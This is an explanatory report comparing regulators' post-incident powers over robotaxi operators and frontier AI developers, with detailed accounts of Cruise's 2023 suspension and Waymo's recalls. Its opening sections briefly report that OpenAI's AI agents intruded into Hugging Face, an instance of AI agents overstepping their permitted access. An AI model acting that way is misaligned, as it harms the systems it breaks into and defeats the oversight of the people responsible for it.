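# What regulators can do after an incident: robotaxi operators and frontier AI developers compared

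## What regulators can do after an incident

Post-incident leverage is what a public authority can make a company do, or stop doing, after something has gone wrong. It varies widely between two industries that depend on artificial intelligence (AI). A robotaxi operator carries passengers in driverless cars; Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the business in the United States. A frontier model developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction.

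California acted against one company from each industry within a week in November 2026. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 16 November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' July intrusion into another AI company, Hugging Face, and asked a judge to order changes, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The DMV's ban bound Waymo immediately, but OpenAI would not have to change anything unless a judge agreed to the attorney general's request.

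### The authorities

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally overseen vehicle safety, while states license drivers and cities manage their roads. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* describes how self-driving cars have blurred this division. Three bodies matter most for robotaxis in California. The DMV issues the permits a company needs to test or deploy automated cars on public roads. To charge passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2020), whose staff review its plans for passenger safety. After one such review, the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's updated plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls (Congressional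 Research Service, 2026).

Frontier models have no equivalent of a motor vehicle department. US state attorneys general enforce consumer-protection and other general laws, and the Federal Trade Commission acts nationally against unfair and deceptive business practices. The US Commerce Department administers export controls and can require a company to get a licence before supplying a particular item abroad. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

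### Six steps from the event to the return

A full response to an incident has six steps: learning of the event, compelling information, stopping the activity, requiring a fix, penalising the company, and setting terms for its return. The California DMV has explicit powers for five of them. It announced its current regulations in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the legal text is in its *Order to Adopt*.

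A regulator must first learn that an incident has happened. Robotaxi operators must send the California DMV the crash reports they already owe NHTSA under its Standing General Order, which has been in force since 2021. The DMV wrote this requirement so that it remains in force in California even if NHTSA rescinds the order. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can also issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. An AI model's misbehaviour may leave no physical evidence and have no outside witness. It can happen inside a developer's own test environment, where outsiders depend heavily on the developer to tell them about it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, addresses this by requiring developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents.

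The DMV can send a company a notice or formal request requiring it to disclose every similar incident, video, the software version and the steps it took afterwards. It can shorten the deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard, and it can suspend the company's permit for failing to respond. Attorneys general tend to start with public pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced one such effort by 15 states after the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorneys general can also force disclosure with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. California's attorney general issued one in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

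The DMV can impose operating restrictions on a robotaxi company without stopping its operations entirely. It can cut the size of the fleet, close a type of road to it, limit its hours or the weather it operates in, or require the company to put a human test driver back in the car. A permit suspension goes further, withdrawing permission to operate until the company meets stated conditions. The DMV must give 30 days' written notice for most violations, but it can act immediately on a shorter list of grounds, including a finding of "imminent hazard", misrepresentation of safety information, and an open NHTSA recall of the driving system. Local emergency officials can act faster still by declaring a temporary exclusion zone, and the operator must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. An attorney general who wanted to stop a developer from training or running a model would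 ordinarily need an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something.

Regulators can require a fix and leave its design to the company. Under the DMV's rules, the company describes how it has dealt with the deficiency, and the department decides whether it is satisfied. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a similar approach to ChatGPT's safety for children, saying, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, The San Francisco Standard, 2025). The DMV, however, can keep the cars off the road while it waits for the company's answer.

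However, California Attorney General Rob Bonta has more ways to penalize a company than the DMV does. The DMV's sections on restriction and suspension name no fine, so the cost to an operator is lost business. Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that his office could seek fines and, depending on the allegations, bring criminal charges.

The DMV must lift a suspension order once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies, but it has no deadline for deciding. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), issued when the DMV suspended the robotaxi company's permits, said there was "no set time for a suspension". A model developer that never needed permission has none to regain, so any conditions on it have to come from a judgment, a settlement or some other law.

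### Why a permit matters

An agency that issues a permit can take it back by its own order. To get a deployment permit in California, an operator of ordinary passenger cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The DMV approves deployment only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Few companies get far in this process. Figures from the California State Assembly show 36 with permits to test with a driver and six that had received permits to test without one. A deployment permit has no expiry date and remains in effect until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

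The bigger effect is on who is hurt by delay. After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force during this time. The department's director, or an employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, so an operator might fairly object that the first reviewer comes from the agency that made the decision. In a lawsuit, by contrast, the developer carries on while the attorney general gathers evidence and argues the case. The attorney general can ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, but must persuade a judge to grant it.

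Authorities can also withhold approvals other than permits. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, and The San Francisco Standard noted that they could complicate or even halt it. They pressed the company on child safety at the same time. The review gave them leverage without an AI permit to withhold, but only while OpenAI wanted their approval for the plan.

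NHTSA, by contrast, is a specialist safety agency with no permit to withdraw. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency intervenes afterwards. Its reach is wide, since NHTSA holds that no vehicle or part may present an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no specific standard exists. But the U.S. Code requires the government to hear the manufacturer's case that there is no safety defect before ordering a recall. The manufacturer can then contest the order in federal court. In the meantime, *49 USC 30121* allows the government to make the manufacturer send owners a provisional notice that describes the alleged defect and discloses the dispute. NHTSA therefore has more power than a plaintiff but less immediate control than the DMV.

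### Orders, recalls, lawsuits and pauses

News reports often say that a company has "pulled" its cars or its model, but the word can mean four quite different actions. Waymo took three of them during the year.

The November freeway ban was an administrative order, a binding decision that an agency made under its own powers. Waymo's June action was a recall, the legal process by which a manufacturer notifies owners of a safety defect and fixes it. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counted 13 construction-zone incidents behind the recall and described the remedy as a software update, which the affected cars had to receive before returning to highways. The press called the recall voluntary, meaning that Waymo filed it before NHTSA ordered one, but a company that has declared a safety defect still has a legal duty to fix it.

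A voluntary pause carries no such duty, and the company can end it at any time. Waymo paused freeway rides in May before it filed the recall. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) that it paused them again in November in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. The DMV did not order the out-of-state pause, but the pause was connected with the DMV's order.

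Finally, an authority can file a civil suit asking a court to impose duties or penalties. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests partly on public nuisance, a claim that someone's conduct unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. The complaint's claims remain allegations until a court rules or the parties settle.

### Two meanings of "strict"

Whether the events of November show that California is stricter with robotaxis than with frontier models depends on what "stricter" means. An authority may be strict because it tolerates little risk and acts on small or unlikely harms, or because it can act quickly once it decides to. For example, a town can post a very low speed limit and employ nobody to enforce it, while its neighbour posts a higher limit and installs cameras.

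The Waymo order fits either meaning. Waymo said that the incursions on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and according to Potter the company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found a falling crash rate per mile, although accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Banning such a company from freeways before anyone was hurt suggests low risk tolerance. But construction crews were working in those closures, earlier fixes had failed, and the DMV left Waymo's cars on surface streets, more than 1,000 of them in Los Angeles alone. The order was also easy to issue, since the department needed no judge or new statute, so an agency with ordinary views about risk might have done the same.

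The stricter treatment of robotaxis may reflect lower risk tolerance, or only better enforcement machinery: the statutes, agencies, permits, reporting duties and staff that let an authority act. If machinery explains most of the difference, a state with weaker permit powers would respond more slowly to the same cars, and any authority with a suitable power would respond quickly to a frontier model. If risk tolerance explains it, authorities would be more lenient with models even when they have the means to act and the danger is comparable. The two explanations are not fully independent, because legislatures often build enforcement machinery in response to risks they already find unacceptable.

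### What makes cases comparable

Seven facts are enough to compare an order against a car company with a lawsuit against a software developer. The freeway ban, as CBS News, Potter and the Los Angeles Times reported it, is a worked example.

| Fact | What it records | Waymo freeway ban, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that prompted action | Three cars entered a closed work zone on 5 November; another tried to pass police slowing traffic on 6 November |
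| Decision-maker | Who could impose the measure | The California DMV |
| Legal test | What that body had to find | An imminent hazard to public safety |
| Days from event to action | Speed of the response | Six from the first event, five from the second |
| Scope | What the company had to stop | Driverless operation and testing on California freeways |
| Penalty | Fines or other punishment | None reported |
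| What ended it | The condition or decision that lifted the measure | Still in force on 18 November; Waymo must show effective corrective action |

The count of days between an incident and the authority's action needs the most care. With a robotaxi, the event and its discovery usually fall close together because other people are on the road. With an AI agent, weeks may pass before anyone outside the company knows, and counting from the event would make the authority look slow for time when it had nothing to act on. Where the two dates differ, both belong in the record. A lawsuit also needs a date for when the company's obligations begin, if they ever do, because that may be months after the attorney general files.

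## Cruise in California: losing a permit after a crash in 2023

The California DMV took every driverless Cruise car off the state's roads in 2023, three years before it barred Waymo from freeways. Cruise, a San Francisco company about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM), had charged passengers for driverless rides since June 2022. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC (2023) announced that it had given Cruise wider authority to do so in San Francisco. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits less than eleven weeks later.

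### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The police report cited both the woman and the driver, and found the driver most at fault. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped.

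The car then started moving again, dragging the woman about 20 feet and reaching seven miles an hour. According to a blog post by Cruise, the software had mistaken the frontal impact for a side impact, and the car tried to pull over. Federal prosecutors later added that it had not detected anyone underneath.

In its orders, the DMV objected to how the car drove in those last 20 feet. It did not fault the car for hitting a person whom another driver had thrown in front of it. Every later accusation that Cruise had withheld information also concerned those 20 feet.

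### What Cruise knew and what officials heard

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. According to the report, a Cruise director posted a message about the car's second movement in the company's incident channel at 3:45 a.m. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and the director replied, "I believe so." Senior leaders had discussed the dragging by that morning, and more than 100 employees had heard of it before the company met the authorities.

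Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event from nine cameras and answer their questions. Its staff did not bring up the dragging themselves. Quinn Emanuel blamed this omission on a preoccupation with the news. Early stories said the Cruise car had caused the crash and left out the Nissan, and executives wanted that corrected. One of them suggested opening the meetings with a four-second clip that made the human driver's fault clear, then showing the full scene. The investigators found no evidence that anyone showed the clip to a regulator.

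Authorities learned different things about the crash on 3 October. NHTSA had a copy of the full video within hours of its meeting. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched it without technical trouble and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The DMV, which met Cruise together with the California Highway Patrol, says that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped and that nobody mentioned any further movement. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, which Hull and Welch (2023) identify as NHTSA in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*.

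This pattern partly supports Cruise's case, because a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent the footage to federal regulators the same day. Hiding it would also have been difficult, because the crash happened on a city street, emergency crews freed the woman from under the car, and several public bodies could compare what they knew.

The DMV asked for the longer video and received it on 13 October. It met Cruise on 11, 13 and 16 October and suspended the company on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. In 2026 the department took six days to act against Waymo over incidents that had injured nobody. Cruise's omission explains some of the difference, but not the 11 days between the full video's arrival and the suspension.

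### Two orders on one day

Cruise held separate permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The California DMV suspended the first in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) and the second in a companion order (California DMV, 2023). In both orders, the DMV objected to the driving and to the company's conduct on 3 October.

| | Commercial service | Driverless testing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding on driving | The cars are not safe for the public's operation (section 228.20(b)(6)) | Public safety requires immediate suspension (section 227.42(c)) |
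| Finding on candour | The company misrepresented safety information (section 228.20(b)(3)) | An act or omission by the company makes its testing an unreasonable risk (section 227.42(b)(5)) |
| What Cruise had to stop | All commercial operation of automated cars on public roads | All driverless test cars on public roads |
| Condition for return | Show that it has corrected the deficiencies | The same |
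| Time to request a hearing | 5 days | 60 days |

The DMV's finding on driving rests on one crash and is cautiously worded. It said the pullover increased the risk of further injury and "may have caused" some, and inferred that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. Neither order cites a crash rate or compares Cruise with human drivers. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, made that comparison on an earnings call the same day, saying that Cruise's cars had far fewer collisions than people do. Even if she was right, an average over all driving does not show whether the car responds safely when someone is underneath it.

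The testing order went further, because it stopped the driverless test cars even though the car in the crash was operating under the commercial permit. The DMV reasoned that the test cars might have the same fault. Until it could determine whether they were safe, it wrote, running them posed "an unreasonable risk to the public". The DMV could therefore stop the cars before establishing whether they were unsafe.

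The DMV tied its finding on candour to safety. It wrote that Cruise's omission hindered the department's ability to evaluate the cars "effectively and timely", and that this put the public at risk. Most of what the department knows about a driverless car's behaviour comes from the company that built it, so when the company leaves something out, the department has less information for judging the danger.

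Either objection would have been enough to stop commercial service. The regulation in force at the time, as reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, allowed immediate suspension for "any of the following reasons", including misrepresentation. The DMV did not say which of its two reasons weighed more, and it did not need to.

To have its suspended permits reinstated, Cruise had to demonstrate "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The orders set no mileage, test or date. The DMV enclosed a form for requesting reinstatement, with spaces for a name, a signature and the date. Cruise could fix its software and demonstrate the result, but it was less clear how it could correct a failure to speak up in a meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise’s driverless cars over safety concerns* reported that the necessary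 steps were not immediately clear. The DMV left one permit in place, which allowed testing with a safety driver in the car.

### Did Cruise show the video?

Cruise immediately rejected the DMV's account. According to Transport Topics, a Cruise spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company had shown DMV officials the full video several times on 3 October, and a DMV spokesperson replied that the department stood by the facts in its order.

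Quinn Emanuel started work the day after the suspension. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and published its findings in January 2024. It concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its 3 October meetings, but that poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three of them. A forensic check could not establish which video Cruise showed the DMV. The firm said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed the failure on poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

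The verdict on intent warrants caution because the investigators interviewed no government officials, so they had only one side's memory of a disputed meeting. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

Cruise's leaders acknowledged that their staff did not explain the dragging in the first meetings with regulators. Even on the account most favorable to Cruise, staff who knew that the car had dragged a woman along the street watched the video stutter in front of a safety agency and did not tell the agency what it was missing. The dispute over whether the video played to the end therefore matters less than the attention it received would suggest. It bears on the staff's motives, but they did not explain the dragging either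 way.

### The Public Utilities Commission

The CPUC's suspension followed the DMV's almost automatically, because under CPUC rules a company's authority to carry passengers in driverless cars depends on its DMV permit. KQED reported that the commission's order covered free rides as well as paid ones. The commission also reserved the right to keep Cruise's authority suspended even if the DMV reinstated its permit.

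The CPUC's separate case about Cruise's candour took longer. According to a declaration the CPUC filed, a Cruise manager phoned one of the commission's analysts on 3 October and said that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, but did not mention that it had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see the full video. Commission staff requested video on 5 October and received the full video on 19 October.

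On 1 December the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties. It counted 15 days, from 3 to 18 October, on which Cruise had failed to give a full account. It also objected to Cruise's public claim that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. The commission did not have to prove intent, because its rules treat omitting essential facts as misleading in itself.

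Cruise offered to settle for $75,000 and asked for mediation. The judge refused mediation because Cruise was the only party to that part of the case and would be negotiating "against and with itself" (CPUC, 2024). Cruise then raised its offer to $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum. It also agreed to give the commission more data on collisions. The commission approved the settlement on 20 June 2024 (Chiem, 2024).

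The $7,500 maximum comes from a statute on passenger carriers that lets the commission fine a company instead of taking away its permit. The December ruling had also cited a general public-utilities statute that allows up to $100,000 per offence and counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. Fifteen days at that rate would have come to $1.5 million. Because the case settled, the commission never had to decide whether the higher rate applied to a robotaxi company.

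### Crash reports, a recall and a criminal charge

Cruise also owed NHTSA written crash reports under the Standing General Order. These reports are supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day report, filed on 3 October, and its ten-day report, filed on 11 October. It first described the dragging in an update on 3 November. These omissions are harder to excuse than the ones in the meetings, because a bad connection could not have caused them. However, NHTSA already had the video when the first report arrived.

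NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement that the agency can enforce in court, took effect on 26 September 2024. It required Cruise to pay $1.5 million within 30 days for filing incomplete reports and to submit a plan for better crash reporting. It also gave NHTSA a regular view of the driving. For two years, which NHTSA could extend to three, Cruise had to meet the agency every quarter and report where its cars drove, how their software changed, which traffic laws they broke and which benchmarks it used to judge its own safety. NHTSA also kept open its separate investigation into whether the cars had a safety defect.

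NHTSA had opened that investigation on 16 October 2023, writing that Cruise's cars might not be exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians. About a month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. The recall was the only federal measure aimed directly at the behaviour that had hurt the woman.

Criminal prosecutors acted last, in November 2024, when the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a deferred prosecution agreement with Cruise (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but can pursue it only if the company breaks its promises. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually for three years.

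Cruise admitted the charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. That fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead. The two can be partly reconciled because the charge concerned the written report to NHTSA, and the prosecutors accepted that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the whole video and that the part with the dragging had failed to play. The admission therefore does not settle what the DMV saw on 3 October, though it makes it difficult to treat the whole episode as a technical mishap.

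### The fines against the cost of standing still

Cruise at first told the Los Angeles Times that the suspension would not affect its service in other states. Two days later it stopped driverless operations everywhere. Hull and Welch counted 400 cars in San Francisco and another 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. No authority outside California had ordered it to stop. Cruise said it wanted to rebuild public trust. Soon afterward, it announced in a post that it was also pausing its supervised and manual driving, which affected about 70 more vehicles. It continued only its closed-course and simulation work. In mid-December it laid off staff across the company.

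| Measure | Date | Sum | What it addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends both driverless permits | 24 October 2023 | None | Driving and candour |
| CPUC suspends passenger service | October 2023 | None | Followed from the DMV's action |
| Cruise halts driverless cars nationwide | 26 October 2023 | None | Voluntary |
| Cruise recalls 950 cars | About a month after the crash | None | Driving |
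| CPUC settlement | 20 June 2024 | $112,500 | Candour |
| NHTSA consent order | 26 September 2024 | $1,500,000 | Candour, with monitoring of driving |
| Federal prosecutors' agreement | November 2024 | $500,000 | Candour |

The three penalties, from two regulators and a federal prosecutor, total $2,112,500. Cruise had spent $1.4 billion in 2023 by late October, according to Hull and Welch, or a little under $5 million a day. The penalties therefore equal less than half a day of the company's spending. The CPUC's rate of $7,500 for each day of withheld information is less than 0.2% of Cruise's daily spending.

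This comparison measures the cost of waiting rather than the damage the suspension caused, because Cruise was already spending at that rate while its cars were on the road. A company developing driverless cars has to keep paying for engineers, vehicles and buildings while it is suspended, but it gains no passengers or driverless miles in return. At that rate, Cruise would have spent about $140 million in a single month off the road, more than 60 times the penalties. IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* (2024) put the reported payment for the injured woman's private claim at between $8 million and $12 million, which is also more than all the fines together.

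The suspension also came faster than the penalties, taking 22 days rather than eight to thirteen months. By the time the penalties came, the company had already suffered most of its potential losses.

In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition. The suspension only partly explains that decision. GM had said on the day of the suspension that it still believed in the technology, and Cruise had been expensive long before the crash. But because of the order, Cruise lost its main market while it was burning cash and planning to expand to more cities. Waymo, which the order did not cover, kept operating in that market.

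### Driving or candour?

All the money Cruise paid to public authorities was for what it said or failed to say. No authority fined it for dragging the woman. If these financial penalties had been the only response, the case would show that regulators dislike being misled, but it would show very little about how much crash risk they accept.

The suspension did far more harm to the company, and the DMV's motive for it is harder to determine. Quinn Emanuel called it the "direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound", implying that Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been honest. The firm was in a weak position to judge this, however, because its assignment excluded the safety of the cars. It examined only the DMV's concerns about communication and left those about safety to engineers.

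A crash in August 2023 offers a rough comparison. A Cruise car got in the way of a fire truck, and the collision injured the passenger. The next day the DMV announced an investigation and said that Cruise would reduce its fleet, but it let the remaining cars keep operating. The Los Angeles Times' account mentions no withheld information. Two months later, after the October crash, the DMV suspended the permits. Concealment is one difference between the cases, but the October injuries also appear to have been more serious, and that crash was the second serious one in a short time. The comparison therefore suggests that candour mattered but doesn't show how much.

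The timing suggests the same thing. The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it acted, which is a long time to leave hundreds of cars on the street if the dragging alone had convinced officials that they were an immediate danger. But the department may have needed those days to question Cruise and establish what the software had done, so the delay is weak evidence at most.

The scope of the orders is the best evidence that the DMV was acting on a safety concern rather than punishing dishonesty. The DMV let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. If it had wanted to punish dishonesty, it would have had every reason to suspend that permit too, since the same company held it. Leaving the permit in place makes sense if the DMV was worried about a car with nobody on board to notice a person underneath.

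Cruise's failure to disclose may not be cleanly separable from the question of how safe its cars were. Once a company omits from its account of a crash that its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, a regulator has to wonder what else is missing and should raise its estimate of the danger, even though the cars drive exactly as they did before. That suspicion was justified here. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports for NHTSA, it found four more that lacked necessary details about the crash or its driving system's role. Those were low-speed crashes with no severe injuries, but the DMV could not have known that in October 2023.

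The suspension is weaker evidence of low risk tolerance than it first appears. California had expanded Cruise's service that August over the objections of San Francisco officials. After the fire-truck crash, the DMV had Cruise reduce its fleet, and when it later suspended Cruise's permits, it left Waymo's in place. These decisions suggest that the state would tolerate considerable trouble from driverless cars, provided it could find out what had happened when one of them hurt somebody.

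## Federal crash reports and recalls: Waymo's software recalls of 2025 and 2026

The Standing General Order, under which Cruise filed its incomplete crash reports, is one of NHTSA's main sources of information about possible defects in automated driving. NHTSA can also press a manufacturer to file a recall, and can order one after a slow procedure.

Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. One concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses, and another cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo reported no collisions from either fault, so the Standing General Order, which covers only crashes, did not require it to report either fault to NHTSA.

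### Which crashes a company must report

NHTSA can demand crash reports on driverless cars under the general vehicle-safety statute, without a new law. Under 49 U.S.C. § 30166(g), the government can require any person to file reports or answer questions "by general or special order". The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to the companies on an attached list, once NHTSA has served them with it. The list includes carmakers such as Ford, parts suppliers such as Bosch, the chip company Nvidia and small shuttle operators. Their reporting duties cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays in charge.

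A company has to report a crash only if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States. A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can count as involved without touching anything. For example, if it brakes without reason and the car behind swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi may have contributed to the crash.

The driving system must also have been in use at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Without this margin, a company could avoid reporting a crash in which the software handed control back to a person just before the impact. The reporting deadline for an automated car depends on how serious the crash was.

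| What happened | When the report is due |
|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment or a tow-away, or a crash in which a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or object | The 15th of the following month |
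| Important new information about a crash in the first row | The 15th of the month after the company receives it |

A company can receive notice of a crash from its car's data, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. It must report the crash even if it has not yet verified the facts. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash quickly because their cars record and transmit so much data. Makers of Level 2 systems may never learn of a crash in a privately owned car, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

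A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty, which in 2025 could reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the daily rate, a single missing report would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so the maximum matters mainly to a company that withholds many reports. The Justice Department can also sue to force a company to answer.

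NHTSA publishes most of what it receives in crash reports. A company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Companies do not have to disclose how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. NHTSA therefore cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports, and an operator with a large fleet can look worse than one with a small fleet even if its cars are safer.

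### The longer deadlines of 2025

Until 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report a crash within one day if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and to update the report within ten days. The Third Amendment, which took effect that day, gives them five days to report and drops the update.

NHTSA also cut other reporting requirements. Companies no longer file monthly reports when they have nothing to report, and two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. A tow-away alone no longer triggers a report for a Level 2 car. Monthly reports no longer cover minor damage from another vehicle hitting a robotaxi. NHTSA estimates in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the companies' total burden will fall from 31,319 hours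 a year to 19,208.

NHTSA says it extended the deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day limit, while the agency itself often took several days to follow up. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash anyway. The Cruise case partly supports this, since NHTSA had the full video within hours of its meeting with the company. But this contact is voluntary and NHTSA cannot fine a company under the order for skipping it, so an operator with something to hide can now wait five days before putting anything in writing.

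In 2026 NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal data collections, to extend its approval of the crash-reporting order for three years "with modification". The modifications are the changes made in 2025, so the request would not loosen the rules a second time. The request does not show whether the office agreed. Separately, the order's reporting duty will lapse in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment on 24 April 2025, unless the agency renews it.

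### How a recall comes about

A manufacturer must recall a vehicle or a piece of equipment if it has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The law covers the risk of an accident as well as the risk of injury in one, so a defect can qualify before it hurts anyone. What counts as "unreasonable" is open to dispute, because every car poses some risk. NHTSA treats driving software as equipment, so a company can recall the software even if nothing is wrong with the car.

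Many cases begin in NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. The office opens a preliminary evaluation to assess how widespread a problem is and what causes it, and can follow with a deeper engineering analysis. It can also send the company formal questions. Manufacturers usually file a recall before the agency reaches a decision. Filing first lets a company describe the defect in its own words, propose the remedy, and avoid a public finding against it.

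If the company refuses to issue a recall, NHTSA has to order one, which takes longer. The agency announces an initial decision that a defect exists, hears the company's response and issues a final decision, which the government may have to defend in court. The cars can generally stay on the road in the meantime.

For that reason, unlike the California DMV, NHTSA cannot normally halt a robotaxi fleet overnight. The agency promises on its website that if it finds a defect, it will ensure that unsafe vehicles "are taken off public roads or remedied, as appropriate", but finding a defect takes time. The vehicle-safety statute gives NHTSA no general power to stop a fleet sooner, so it would need the company's agreement or an injunction, which the Justice Department would have to seek.

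NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from federal standards, such as cars built without a steering wheel, because it can attach conditions to the exemption. Waymo's Jaguars have ordinary controls and do not need an exemption.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus problem began with a software update dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer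 notifies the agency of a defect.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to five miles an hour for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, after news reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt, although the federal government had by then required crash reports from automated-driving companies for four years.

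Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular software release. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus.

On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had stopped driving, or planned to stop, at the times when Austin's pupils board and leave their buses, as the school district wanted. She also asked about the software fix and whether Waymo intended to file a recall. Waymo refused to stop at those hours, according to a district spokesman in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA would have had less reason to ask about stopping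 if it could have ordered the cars off the streets itself.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The next day NHTSA sent a formal letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the new software at least 23 days earlier.

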